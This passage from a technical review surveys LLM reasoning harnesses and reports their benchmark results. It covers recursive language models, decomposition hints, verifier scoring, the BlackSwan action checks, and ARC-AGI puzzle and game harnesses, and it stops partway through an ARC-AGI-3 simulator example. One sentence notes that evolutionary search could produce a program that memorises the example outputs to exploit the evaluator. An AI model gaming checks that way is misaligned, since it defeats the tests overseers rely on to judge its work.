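    session = a Python session with the prompt in a variable
    give the session a function that calls rlm on any text
    history = [the prompt's length and first few characters]
    repeat:
        code    = model(history)
        output  = run the code in the session
        history = history + code + [the output's length and first few characters]
        if the code has set the variable Final:
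            return Final
```

For example, one test prompt contains a long list of questions from numbered users. The task is to list every pair of users who both asked at least one question about a number or a place. The top-level (root) model receives only the prompt's length and beginning, so it first prints a few lines to determine the format. It then writes a loop that sends batches of lines to sub-calls, which label each question by type. Ordinary code uses the labels to find the pairs of users and stores the list in a variable. In one run on a task of this type, the list had 10,731 pairs.

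The root model never has to read the whole prompt or write the whole answer, because both are stored in variables. It can also start thousands of sub-calls with a few lines of code. Many other harnesses require the model to write out each sub-task separately, which limits how many it can delegate.

Running the code in this loop exposes syntax errors and lets the model inspect intermediate results, but the loop ends as soon as the code sets `Final`, without any test of the answer. The oracle is therefore the root model's decision to stop.

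### Solving a dependency graph layer by layer

For problems made of many linked sub-problems, Zhang and colleagues add a page of instructions, which they call decomposition hints. The hints tell the root model to work in five steps:

1. **Plan.** One sub-call extracts the dependency graph without solving anything. It copies each sub-problem word for word, lists the sub-problems that it depends on, notes any cycles, and describes how to build the final answer.
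2. **Solve in layers.** A sub-problem is ready once the root model has stored every answer it depends on. The root model sends out all the ready sub-problems at once. Each sub-call sees only its own question and the earlier values it needs, and returns only a value.
3. **Verify.** The root model checks each value before any other sub-problem uses it. It can ask for a second opinion, by sending the question again in different words and accepting the value only if the answers agree. It can also test whether the value is plausible, for example whether it has the right sign, range and units. If a check fails, the root model sends the question again with the reason.
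4. **Handle cycles.** If some sub-problems depend on each other in a circle, the root model guesses one value and tests whether the guess is consistent.
5. **Assemble.** The root model builds the final answer by looking up stored values, with no new calculation.

The hints forbid the root model from solving anything with code. If it starts writing a program that enumerates, simulates or searches, it must stop and delegate the sub-problem. Code may still check a single candidate, but the only checks the hints describe for an ordinary value are second opinions and plausibility tests.

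A second opinion works like the voting in the Towers of Hanoi system, with a required lead of two. If each call is independently right with probability 0.8 and there is only one rival answer, then by the same formula about 94% of accepted values are right. A chain of 20 such values would be entirely right only about 30% of the time. If one call's misreading of the question is always repeated by the other, only 80% of accepted values are right.

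Two details of the hints weaken the checks further. Sub-calls return only a value, without a derivation, so nobody can look for a faulty step the way the verification agent in Rethlas does. The loop in the sample code also puts each reply into the table of verified answers without checking it, and the next layer reads from that table. A root model that copied the loop as written would skip verification entirely.

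### A cycle worked through

Suppose Ann's and Ben's ages add up to 25, Ben is twice as old as Cal, and Cal is a year younger than Ann. If the planner makes each age a sub-problem, Ann's age depends on Ben's, Ben's on Cal's, and Cal's on Ann's, so none of them is ever ready to be solved. The root model breaks the circle by guessing Ann's age, computing the others from it, and checking whether the last condition gives the same age for Ann.

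| Guess for Ann | Cal (Ann − 1) | Ben (2 × Cal) | Ann again (25 − Ben) | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 8 | 17 | 12 |
| 6 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 9 |
| 9 | 8 | 16 | 9 | 0 |

Feeding the result back in as the next guess would not work here. A guess of 17 makes Cal 16, Ben 32 and Ann −7, which is further off than before. Under the hints, the root model should record its trials and have a sub-call use the previous miss to propose the next guess. In this example, the miss (the result minus the guess) falls by 3 for every year added to the guess for Ann's age, so the third guess should be 9.

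This is the closest the hints come to forward simulation, but model calls also work out the consequences of each guess. If the model treated "twice as old" as "two years older" in every call for Ben's age, the constraint would hold with Ann at 12, Cal at 11 and Ben at 13, and all three ages would look plausible. A second opinion would catch the mistake only if the reworded question led the model to interpret the phrase correctly.

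### Results on chained reasoning problems

Zhang and colleagues tested the hints on LongCoT-mini, a benchmark of problems built from interdependent sub-problems in five subjects. They used GPT-5.2 with a recursion depth of one, so sub-calls could not make further calls. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Condition | Overall | Math | Chemistry | Computer science | Logic | Chess |
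|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 38.7 | 26.0 | 37.0 | 40.4 | 53.6 | 36.6 |
| GPT-5.2 with hints, no harness | 28.6 | 37.0 | 27.0 | 32.0 | 19.1 | 30.0 |
| Recursive harness | 50.6 | 5.6 | 50.0 | 11.0 | 86.7 | 93.0 |
| Recursive harness with hints | 65.6 | 32.0 | 52.0 | 46.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

Without hints, the harness raised the overall score by 12 points. Scores rose by more than 30 points in both chess and logic, but fell from 26.0 to 5.6 in mathematics and from 40.4 to 11.0 in computer science. Presumably code can solve much of a chess or logic puzzle, while the mathematics problems need reasoning that the root model did not delegate. The hints include a warning that trying to "just think harder" in the Python session scores about zero.

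With hints, the harness beat GPT-5.2 alone in every subject. When GPT-5.2 received a version of the hints without the harness, its overall score fell to 28.6, and Zhang and colleagues report that it often became confused. However, the best mathematics score in the table, 37.0, came from the hints without the harness.

Adding hints to the harness raises the score from 50.6 to 65.6, and this comparison comes closest to separating the effect of checking from that of splitting. The plain harness can already split problems, and the hints add a rule to verify every value. But they also prescribe how to split, require a table of answers, and discourage solving with code, any of which could explain the 15-point gain. The difference between 28.6 and 65.6 has another cause, because both conditions include the hints but only the 65.6 condition has separate sub-calls and a Python session.

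A clean experiment would keep the harness and the hints and remove only the verification step. It would also record how often the root model ran the checks and how many wrong values those checks caught. GPT-5.2 alone would need enough extra samples to match the number of calls in the harness. Researchers have made this kind of comparison for coding tasks with tests.

### Deeper recursion

Zhang and colleagues also varied the recursion depth on four tasks with long prompts. At depth 0, the model can run code on the prompt but cannot make sub-calls. At depth 1, it can call an ordinary model. At depths 2 and 3, its sub-calls can have Python sessions and make sub-calls of their own.

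CodeQA contains questions about a code repository, and BrowseComp-Plus contains questions whose answers are spread over several of 1,000 documents. OOLONG requires labeling nearly every line of a long list and adding up the results, and OOLONG-Pairs requires finding pairs of entries, as in the example with numbered users. The GPT-5 runs used the smaller GPT-5-mini for sub-calls. Scores for OOLONG-Pairs are F1, which penalizes both missing and wrong pairs, and the others are percentages of correct answers.

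| Root model and depth | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5, depth 0 | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| GPT-5, depth 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5, depth 2 | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5, depth 3 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder alone | 20.0 | 0.0 | 36.0 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder, depth 0 | 66.0 | 46.0 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
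| Qwen3-Coder, depth 1 | 56.0 | 44.7 | 48.0 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder, depth 2 | 54.0 | 68.0 | 26.0 | 19.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, depth 3 | 44.0 | 68.7 | 32.0 | 21.1 |

Much of the improvement comes from depth 0, which has no recursion. Storing the prompt in a variable is enough to raise GPT-5's score from 0 to 88% on BrowseComp-Plus, where the documents don't fit in its context window. Recursion matters most for GPT-5 on OOLONG-Pairs, where the score rises with each increase in depth, from 43.9 to 76.0, and the average cost per query falls from $0.69 to $0.39. OOLONG-Pairs has only 20 queries, so the individual steps are uncertain, but the overall rise is large.

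Greater recursion depth lowered Qwen3-Coder's CodeQA score from 66 to 44. Zhang and colleagues attribute the model's poorer results at greater depth to syntax errors. Its code fails much more often than GPT-5's, and at greater depth the sub-calls must write code too, so the same failures occur at more levels.

This explains only part of the pattern. The CodeQA score had already fallen by ten points at depth 1, where the sub-calls are ordinary model calls that write no code. On BrowseComp-Plus, Qwen3-Coder gained 23 points between depths 1 and 2, when its sub-calls began to write code. Poor decisions about what to delegate may have contributed. Without a warning in the prompt, Qwen3-Coder would start thousands of sub-calls for a basic task.

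*Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) partially replicated *Recursive Language Models*, testing the harness with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. On a simple retrieval task, finding one phrase or number in a long text, both models scored 100% without the harness. With it, DeepSeek fell to 85% at depth 1 and 70% at depth 2, and Kimi fell to 90% at both depths. On OOLONG, DeepSeek rose from 0 to 42.1% at depth 1 but reached only 33.7% at depth 2, while Kimi dropped from 86.6% to 60% at depth 1 and 55% at depth 2. In these tests, the harness helped only where the model alone had failed, which fits the crossover that Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues found.

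### What recursion makes possible in theory

Extra recursion depth could let a model solve problems that are otherwise out of reach, even if it often fails in practice. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) studies a simplified recursive model that can write one marker to open a sub-problem in a fresh context and another to return an answer. Only the answer goes back to the parent context, and the rest of the sub-problem's text is discarded.

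Their theorems compare what a model can solve when each context is limited to about S tokens, where S is at least the input length.

| Arrangement | Problems it can solve | If S is polynomial in the input length |
|---|---|---|
| No recursion | Those that take about S steps, and none that take much more than S² | P (polynomial time) |
| A fixed number of levels | Those that need about S units of memory, however many steps they take | PSPACE (polynomial memory) |
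| Unlimited depth | Those that take up to 2^(cS) steps, for any constant c | EXPTIME (exponential time) |

The limit in the middle row also applies to a model that periodically summarizes its own context. Recursion can therefore do more than summarization, but only if its depth is not fixed.

One proof of the result in the last row simulates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. To find the symbol in a cell at step t, the model makes recursive calls to find the symbols in that cell and its neighbors at step t − 1, and so on back to the input. Each call needs to store only the input, a step number and a position. Numbers up to 2^S take only about S binary digits, so calls with short contexts can together carry out an exponentially long computation.

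If each question leads to three more, tracing one cell back 20 steps takes about 3.5 billion calls at the lowest level. But only 441 different questions occur, so storing the answers in a table removes almost all of the work. The hints use a table for the same purpose, but a wrong value in it affects every sub-problem that looks it up.

Yang and colleagues describe the harness of Zhang and colleagues as shallow recursion, with no more power than summarization. This comparison is questionable because the theorem counts everything that a call stores, including the harness's workspace, but a Python session can hold millions of tokens outside the model's context. On OOLONG-Pairs, GPT-5 scored 0.1 with repeated summarization and 58.0 with recursion of depth 1. The theorems also concern what a suitably built model could compute if every call were right. The error rates of real models may matter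 more.

Yang and colleagues also trained small models to judge positions in Go on a 4×4 board. Their results show that a model can reach the right answer through wrong reasoning, which a check of the final answer alone would miss. All the models learned from the same game-tree searches. An ordinary model that wrote out its search in one sequence named the winner correctly 96.9% of the time, and the recursive model did so 99.2% of the time. When the researchers replayed each search and counted an answer only if every move was legal and every conclusion followed, the ordinary model's score fell to 81.6%, but the recursive model's fell only to 96.9%.

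Separate contexts can also change what a model learns. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, trained pairs of small models on the same arithmetic programs. One model in each pair received the full record of the computation at every step, and the other received only the current sub-problem. Both were nearly perfect on new programs similar in length to those in training. When the record was 1.5 to 2 times as long as the longest in training, the model with separate contexts scored 99.6% and the other 14.2%.

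The model with the full record had apparently learned shortcuts. In one experiment, a value from deep in the computation always matched the final answer during training but not in the test. The model with the full record gave that value 92.7% of the time and got only 7% of the answers right, while the model without the full record got 87.3% right. These are small models trained for the purpose, so the results may not carry over to a harness that prompts an existing model. Still, they suggest a reason to give a verifier only the question and the answer, since it then cannot copy a mistake from the surrounding work. The drawback is that a sub-call cannot recover information that its parent did not pass on.

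### Scoring candidates more finely

A harness without a simulator can also get more information from each judgment. The usual method is to ask the judge model for a score and keep the one it writes. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead averages the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model assigns to it. Suppose a judge gives one candidate 15 with probability 0.6 and 16 with probability 0.4, and gives another 15 with probability 0.6 and 12 with probability 0.4. The usual method records 15 for both, but the expected scores are 15.4 and 13.8, so the first candidate wins.

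The full method uses a 20-level scale and averages the expected score over several criteria and repeated judgments. The judge scores two candidates at a time, and a formula converts the difference in their scores into a probability that the first is better. To avoid comparing every pair, the harness first arranges the candidates in a random ring and compares neighbors. Each candidate is shown first once and second once, which offsets any bias toward one position. The harness then compares every candidate with the few that did best. With 20 candidates and three leaders, this takes at most 74 comparisons, compared with 190 for all pairs.

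Kwok and colleagues tested the method on Terminal-Bench V2, a set of tasks that agents carry out through a computer's command line. Ordinary judging produced ties in 27% of comparisons. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, a finer scoring scale raised the share of pairs in which the successful attempt scored higher from 73.1% to 77.5%. Sixteen repeated judgments raised it from 74.7% to 77.4%. Combining three criteria gave 78.3%, while no single criterion gave more than 76.4%. These gains are modest, and the judge still gets more than a fifth of the pairs wrong.

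Choosing among attempts this way, the harness completed 86.5% of the tasks. When Kwok and colleagues pooled the attempts of every system on the benchmark's leaderboard, at least one attempt succeeded on 98.9% of the tasks, so better selection could in principle still raise the completion rate a lot. But the method only ranks candidates, so if all of them are wrong, it returns a wrong one, whereas a plan validator would reject them all.

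One of their examples shows how a judge can reach a more reliable verdict by using a simulation that it did not run. Two agents had each rewritten a slow database query to speed it up. The first waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the two outputs. The second built a new database and never made the comparison on the real one. The judge saw this difference in the records of their work and preferred the first agent.

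### Looking for evidence against an action

*Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) presents BlackSwan, a harness that lets the model gather new evidence before it judges an action. BlackSwan checks each action that would change something, such as a payment, before the agent carries it out. Suppose a user asks an agent to split a dinner bill among the people who attended. The agent can confirm the amount and the guest list and still charge someone who canceled by message.

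BlackSwan's check has three stages. The model first states what the action should achieve. It then lists specific ways the action could be wrong, each tied to a part of the code, such as the list of people to charge. It looks for evidence only after this list of suspicions is final, using actions that read data without changing anything. In the dinner example, it could search the messages for cancellations. If the evidence confirms any suspicion, the harness blocks the action and the agent drafts another. Suspicions that the agent can't settle before acting don't block the action.

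Oh and colleagues tested BlackSwan on AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps. With Qwen3.5-27B in its reasoning mode, an agent without checks completed 58.4% of the 417 hardest tasks, and BlackSwan completed 84.7%. The strongest competing result was 69.8%, reported by ACCORD's developers. ACCORD also reads data before acting, but it looks for evidence that the action is right.

A further experiment, with reasoning mode off, varied the question that the model asks and whether it must write down its concerns before looking for evidence:

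| What the model looks for | Concerns fixed in advance | Concerns formed while checking |
|---|---|---|
| Ways the action could be wrong | 81.6% | 72.7% |
| Conditions the action needs | 76.0% | 72.6% |

Asking how the action could be wrong helped only when the model fixed its list of concerns before testing any of them. Oh and colleagues argue that a model that raises and tests concerns together tends to raise those it expects to resolve easily. Dependency-graph harnesses could also have the model list its concerns first, but a chain of mathematics problems has no messages or records to look up, so the model would still have to test those concerns through more reasoning.

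On three of the four models tested, BlackSwan completed 1.39 to 2.25 times as many tasks as the agent without checks, but cost 1.5 to 9.4 times as much. It can also get stuck when an instruction is ambiguous, because the checking model may flag the same suspected problem in every new draft.

BlackSwan is still far from a sound verifier because it misses most failures. When an agent was about to end a task, BlackSwan blocked the final action in 20.7% of the runs that failed and 2.9% of those that succeeded. ACCORD blocked 1.8% and 4.1% respectively, so only BlackSwan's verdicts help identify failed runs. The most common error was that the agent never made a required change, which is hard to catch by checking one proposed action at a time.

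## Grid puzzles whose rules are tested on worked examples

Grid puzzles from the ARC-AGI benchmarks fall between the last two cases. A computer can run a candidate rule exactly, as it can with a plan, but it can check the rule against only a few worked examples. The score depends on a new grid whose answer the harness doesn't have, so a rule can match every cell of every example and still be wrong.

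François Chollet, an AI researcher, published the first of these benchmarks, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019 to measure how well a system learns something new rather than how much it has memorized. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, uses the same format with harder puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the format. Each puzzle has a few pairs of input and output grids, typically three, and one or more new input grids. Each grid has at most 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell holds one of ten values, which people see as colors. A hidden rule turns every input into its output. The solver must infer the rule from the pairs and produce the output for each new input, with two attempts per input.

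Every puzzle has its own rule, which uses only ideas that small children have, such as objects and counting. Between two and ten members of the public tried each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, and at least two of them solved it.

### A puzzle with two rules that fit

In this small puzzle, 0 is an empty cell and the other digits are colors:

```
          Example 1     Example 2     New grid

input     0 2 0         3 0 0         0 0 0
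          0 0 0         0 0 0         0 0 4
          0 0 0         0 0 0         0 0 0

output    0 0 0         0 0 0
          0 0 0         0 0 0           ?
          0 2 0         3 0 0
```

The harness prompts the model for a rule instead of the missing grid because it can test a rule against the worked examples. Suppose the model first proposes rotating the grid by half a turn. This moves the 2 from the top center to the bottom center, which matches example 1. In example 2, it puts the 3 at the bottom right instead of the bottom left. The harness sends back the two cells that differ, and the model changes its rule to "flip the grid upside down". Both examples now match, so the harness accepts the rule.

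Flipping the new grid leaves the 4 where it is. But the puzzle's maker may have meant that colored cells fall to the bottom, which would put the 4 in the bottom right corner. Both examples fit either rule, because their colored cells start in the top row, where falling and flipping give the same result. The same problem arose with the four numbers whose squares left the same remainder.

Imbue, an AI company that built a harness for the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, describes a real puzzle in *Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (2026). All three examples have a red dividing line with a pattern to its left. In one new input, the line is yellow and stops short of the full height. In another, it is green and the pattern is on the right. A program that looks for a red line gets every example right but fails on both of these inputs. People quickly see that the color and the side don't matter.

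### Rules written as Python code

In the most common design, the model writes the rule as a Python function that takes a grid and returns a grid. Execution is exact, so a mismatch with a worked example always means the code is wrong. Running a function usually takes almost no compute compared with the model call that wrote it.

The company Poetiq built the best-known harness of this kind. According to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025), the model writes code for each puzzle, the harness runs the code, checks it and has errors fixed, and several independent runs contribute to the final answer. Poetiq chooses among results by consensus, according to Imbue.

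Imbue's own harness uses evolutionary search, which keeps a population of programs and repeatedly changes the better ones. It works as follows:

1. The population starts with one program that returns its input unchanged.
2. The harness picks a parent program at random, favoring those with high scores.
3. The model receives the parent's code, all the examples, the new inputs, the parent's accuracy on each example and a picture of its output with the wrong cells highlighted. It describes the rule in English and then writes a new program.
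4. The harness runs the new program on all the inputs. It keeps the program only if at least one output differs from before, so that trivial rewrites don't fill the population.
5. The search stops once two programs pass a target score, or after at most 16 rounds. For each new input, the harness submits the two best-scoring outputs that differ from each other.

Some prompts ask for a small correction and others for a completely new interpretation of the puzzle, which helps the search leave a dead end. A quarter of the time, the model is given three parents and tries to combine their rules.

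Correctness on the examples makes up 90% of a program's score. An output earns partial credit for each correct cell. The unchanged input scores 0.2, a nearly perfect grid just under 0.9 and a perfect one 1. A reasoning model's judgment of how well the rule carries over to the new inputs makes up another 7%, and the simplicity of the code makes up the last 3%. If the correctness score is an average over three examples, a single wrong cell in one of them lowers the total by about 0.03, less than the 0.07 that depends on the model's judgment. The search can therefore rank a slightly faulty rule above one that fits every example if the model judges that the faulty rule carries over much better.

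Scores on this benchmark are hard to interpret without knowing which set of puzzles was used. The public puzzles are online and can end up in a model's training data. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, keeps a semi-private set of 120 puzzles for its leaderboard and a fully private set for its competition. It has sent the semi-private puzzles to commercial models. The Decoder reports that, in Poetiq's own analysis, many models did much worse on semi-private puzzles than on public ones. Poetiq scored 75% with GPT-5.2 on the public set, for under $8 a puzzle, so that score can't be compared with the figures in the next table.

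On the semi-private set, ARC Prize (2025) verified that Poetiq's harness raised Gemini 3 Pro from 31% to 54%. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) gives the exact costs for Poetiq and for Gemini 3 Deep Think, Google's own mode for longer reasoning:

| System, semi-private ARC-AGI-2 | Solved | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro alone | 31% | $0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 45% | $77.16 |
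| Gemini 3 Pro in Poetiq's harness | 54% | $30.57 |

Poetiq beat Deep Think by about 11 puzzles at 40% of the cost. It cost about 38 times as much as Gemini 3 Pro alone, which works out to roughly $130 for each puzzle it solved beyond the number Gemini 3 Pro solved. TechTalks says the system makes fewer than two requests per puzzle on average, but that is hard to reconcile with the cost, so the figure probably counts something other than model calls. Poetiq's solver handles only ARC puzzles, whereas Deep Think is a general product. Poetiq says the system behind its solver is meant for general use.

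Imbue measured its search on the public set:

| Model, public ARC-AGI-2 | Alone | With Imbue's search | Cost per puzzle with search | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 12.1% | 34.0% | $2.67 | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.0% | 61.4% | $2.42 | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.1% | 95.1% | $8.71 | 59% |

Imbue attributes the smaller gain for Gemini 3.1 Pro to saturation, since a model that starts at 88% has little room to improve. As a share of the puzzles that each model failed alone, though, the gain is the largest of the three. A strong model seems to make better use of the search but has fewer puzzles left to solve. The seven-point gain amounts to about eight puzzles out of 120.

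Neither table shows how much of the gain came from feedback and how much from extra tries, and the same is true of o1-preview's results in the planning loop.

### Rules written in English and carried out by a model

Jeremy Berman, an independent entrant, led the ARC-AGI-1 leaderboard in December 2024 with a Python harness that scored 53.6% on the semi-private set. The harness, described in *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*, revised its best functions until one reproduced every example or the search reached its limit. He gave up Python for ARC-AGI-2 because he thought the new rules often depend on context in ways that make the code long and brittle.

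Berman's *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* describes a harness that evolves English instructions, using xAI's Grok-4 for every role. Grok-4 first writes 30 candidate instructions for a puzzle. To test each one, the harness has a separate Grok-4 call apply it to an example's input and write out the predicted output grid. The harness scores the instruction by how many examples it gets right, with partial credit for correct cells.

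If no instruction gets every example right, the model revises each of the five best separately. For each revision, it sees the instruction, the grids that resulted from it, the correct grids and a text map of the cells that differ. If there is still no perfect instruction, the harness puts the five best into one prompt and asks the model to write five new ones that combine their strengths. This makes at most 40 candidates in total. Berman limited the pooling because reasoning models write so much that more than two instructions overflow the context on many puzzles, and because extra material sometimes made the reasoning worse.

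This forward simulation can introduce two errors that exact execution avoids. Suppose the model applies a correct instruction accurately on 90% of grids, independently each time. With three examples, the instruction passes them all only 73% of the time. In the other 27% of cases, the harness rejects the correct instruction, and the map of differing cells prompts the model to revise it unnecessarily. Even when the instruction passes, the model still has to apply it to the new grid, and one answer in ten will be wrong.

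If errors were independent across runs, running each grid three times and taking the majority would raise accuracy per grid to about 97% and the chance of passing three examples to 92%, while tripling the compute. But Berman describes models that reason for 20 minutes, declare an obviously lopsided shape symmetrical, and can't see the mistake when told about it. A model that misreads a shape this way will probably misread it on all three runs.

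When a language model carries out the instructions, a bad instruction can also pass the test. If the wording is vague, the model may infer what was meant and produce the right grid anyway. The same flexibility can help on the new grid, where a model instructed to find the red line may use a yellow line that has the same role, while Python code that looks for red fails. It is hard to tell from a correct grid whether the instruction was good or the model made up for its flaws.

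ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists Berman's English harness at 29.4% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 set in September 2025, for $3,648 in total, or about $30 a puzzle. The closest comparison is a Python harness from the same month by Eric Pang, another independent entrant. It builds a library of useful functions as it goes, and scored 26.0% on the same set for $476, or about $4 a puzzle. The English harness therefore solved about four more puzzles for nearly eight times the money, and a gap that small could easily be chance. Berman also reached 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1, at $8.42 a puzzle, but he had changed both the model and the language since his Python version, so it's unclear how much of the rise came from using English.

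Imbue also tried English-only rules, but they brought no significant gain and cost much more, so it kept the English description only as a first step before the code. Its 95.1% score with Python also counts against the idea that ARC-AGI-2 rules are too intricate for code, at least when a strong model writes it. Some harnesses still use English rules. One from the company Noemon, which refines a set of instructions, scored 92.5% with Gemini 3.1 Pro in April 2026, on puzzles that the leaderboard labels as a public training set.

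### How long a harness stays ahead

The lead that a harness gives has been short-lived. Three times, a newer model matched a harness's score without one:

| Harness | Score | Later model without the harness | Score | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berman, with Grok-4, September 2025 | 29.4% | Gemini 3 Pro, late 2025 | 31% | Semi-private |
| Poetiq, with Gemini 3 Pro, late 2025 | 54% | GPT-5.2 Pro, by the start of 2026 | 54.2% | Semi-private |
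| Imbue, with Gemini 3.1 Pro, early 2026 | 95.1% | Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | About 95% | Public |

Gemini 3 Pro cost $0.81 a puzzle, while Berman's harness cost about $30. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 90.4% on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2 and 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1. In early 2025, leading models had scored under 5% on ARC-AGI-2.

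Part of the explanation is that the models now run a similar loop in their own reasoning. ARC Prize quotes passages in which a model proposes an arrangement, identifies a constraint it breaks, and starts again. On one puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens and Deep Think used 138,000. In 2025, ARC Prize expected general improvements from harnesses to become part of the commercial models in this way.

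A harness can add only a little to the newest models on these puzzles, since Opus 5 at its highest setting failed only 6 of the 120 public ones. If a search like Imbue's removed the same share of failures as it did for Gemini 3.1 Pro, it would solve three or four of those six. Opus 5 at its second-highest setting solved three of them, so some of the remaining failures are due to chance and another try would fix them. Imbue cites a harness by Confluence Lab that had already reached 97.9% on the same public set at $11.77 a puzzle.

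The puzzles are still harder to solve at low cost. Chollet and colleagues report that the winner of the 2025 competition, which limits computing power, scored 24% on the private set for $0.20 a puzzle. In *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* (2026), ARC Prize set a target of 85% under such limits and made 2026 the benchmark's last year as an official contest.

### Choosing among rules that fit

The final scores give an upper bound on how often a harness fails a puzzle because it accepted a wrong rule that fits the examples. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, Imbue's search failed on about 4.9% of the public set, so it lost at most about one puzzle in 20 this way. For Poetiq on Gemini 3 Pro the bound is 46%, which is too high to be informative. A single accepted rule may be wrong more often than these bounds suggest, because some puzzles are solved on the second attempt. Researchers could measure the error rate directly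 by counting how many of the rules that reproduce all the examples give a wrong output for the new grid. They would need only the logs of a run on the public set, where the answers are available.

The false-accept rate matters most on hard puzzles, where few of the model's rules are right, as the formula for false accepts implies. An ARC puzzle has fewer tests than most programming problems, but each test compares a whole grid, so a wrong rule is unlikely to pass by accident. Most wrong rules that pass are sensible readings of the examples, like flipping in the small puzzle, so they are hard to spot.

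An extreme case is a program that stores the example outputs and returns them when it recognizes the inputs. This is one of many ways evolutionary search can exploit an evaluator. Hiding one example from the model and using it only for the check would catch such a program, but not the flipping rule, because a model could infer that rule from either example alone and it would correctly predict the other.

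One way harnesses deal with the problem is to keep looking for candidates after finding a rule that fits. Imbue's search continues until it has two high-scoring programs and submits two different outputs, so in the small puzzle it could submit both the flipped grid and the one where the 4 has fallen. This works if the search finds the right rule and no more than two answers are plausible. A third rule, "move every colored cell down two rows", also fits both examples and pushes the 4 off the grid, so the harness would have to leave out one of three plausible answers.

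When a harness has more candidate answers than attempts, it can choose by majority vote. Poetiq does this, and so does SOAR, a system that trains a model on its own searches. According to Trelis, in *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*, SOAR votes on the output grids and takes into account how well each program did on the examples. Voting on grids makes sense because many differently written programs express the same rule. As with the Towers of Hanoi moves, though, the right answer has to be the most common one. Suppose the cells are meant to fall, but 60% of the accepted rules flip the grid and 40% make the cells fall. One rule picked at random is right 40% of the time, while a majority vote among nine is right only 27% of the time. Here the second attempt matters more than the vote, because submitting the two most common answers would solve the puzzle.

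Preferring simple rules assumes that the puzzle's author chose a rule that is short in the language the harness uses. Imbue measures simplicity by the number of fixed numbers and colors in the code and by the code's length. It found that, among programs that fit every example, simpler ones were slightly more likely to be right on the new grid, and it gives simplicity only 3% of the score. The low weight seems right, because a harness that preferred short code would choose flipping a grid, which takes one short expression in Python, over making cells fall, which takes several operations.

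Imbue's 7% for carrying over to the new inputs addresses the problem more directly. A model given the new grid could detect that flipping it changes nothing and choose the falling rule instead, because a flip would make an odd puzzle. This depends on how well the model predicts what a puzzle author would do, and the proposer may make the same mistakes. Models may have learned some of this from ARC puzzles in their training data. ARC Prize noticed Gemini 3 Deep Think using the benchmark's color names for the digits, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor any colors. ARC Prize thinks such familiarity raises scores but can't tell by how much.

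None of these methods adds evidence about the rule. One more example with a colored cell in the middle row would determine the small puzzle's rule, but ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 fix the examples in advance. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, an agent can act to get the observation it needs.

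## Unknown games in which the agent writes its own simulator

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games that ARC Prize released in March 2026. The agent isn't told the rules or the goal, so it has to infer both from what happens when it acts. It also has no simulator for testing plans, so several harnesses have the agent write one in Python and check it by replaying the moves it has already made.

### The games and the score

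*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's report on the benchmark, describes the format. Each turn, the agent sees a frame, a 64-by-64 grid of cells with 16 possible colors, and takes one action. Depending on the game, it can press one of up to five keys, undo its last action or click on a cell. Nothing changes between turns. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine mechanics from earlier ones. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of the ten members of the public who tried it completed every level.

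An agent that completes a level scores (h/a)², where a is the number of actions it used and h is a human baseline, roughly the median among the people who completed the level. Beating the baseline earns only a small bonus. If the baseline is 10 actions, an agent that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Each level is weighted by its number, so level 3 counts three times as much as level 1. In a game with six levels, completing only the first therefore earns at most 1/21 of the points, or 4.8%. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

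Only actions in the game count toward a, not reasoning, writing code or simulating moves. An agent with an accurate simulator can therefore reject a thousand plans without lowering its score.

Besides the 25 public games, ARC Prize keeps 55 semi-private and 55 fully private games. The public games are easier than the others and share few mechanics with them. ARC Prize warns against treating public scores as a measure of progress, and has released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. When the benchmark came out, the best model on the semi-private games, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%.

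### A simulator written after two moves

Suppose the first frame of a much smaller game is a single row, 2 0 0 5 0 0 9, where 0 is an empty cell and the other digits are colors. The agent presses "right" twice, and each time the 2 moves one cell to the right. The agent guesses that the goal is to reach the 9, and writes this model, in which x is the column of the 2, counting from zero:

```
def engine(state, action):
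    x = state["x"]
    if action == "right":
        x = x + 1
    if action == "left":
        x = x - 1
    status = "LEVEL_COMPLETED" if x == 6 else "RUNNING"
    return {"x": x}, status
```

Replaying the two presses through this model reproduces both recorded frames. In the model, four more presses complete the level, so the agent starts on that plan:

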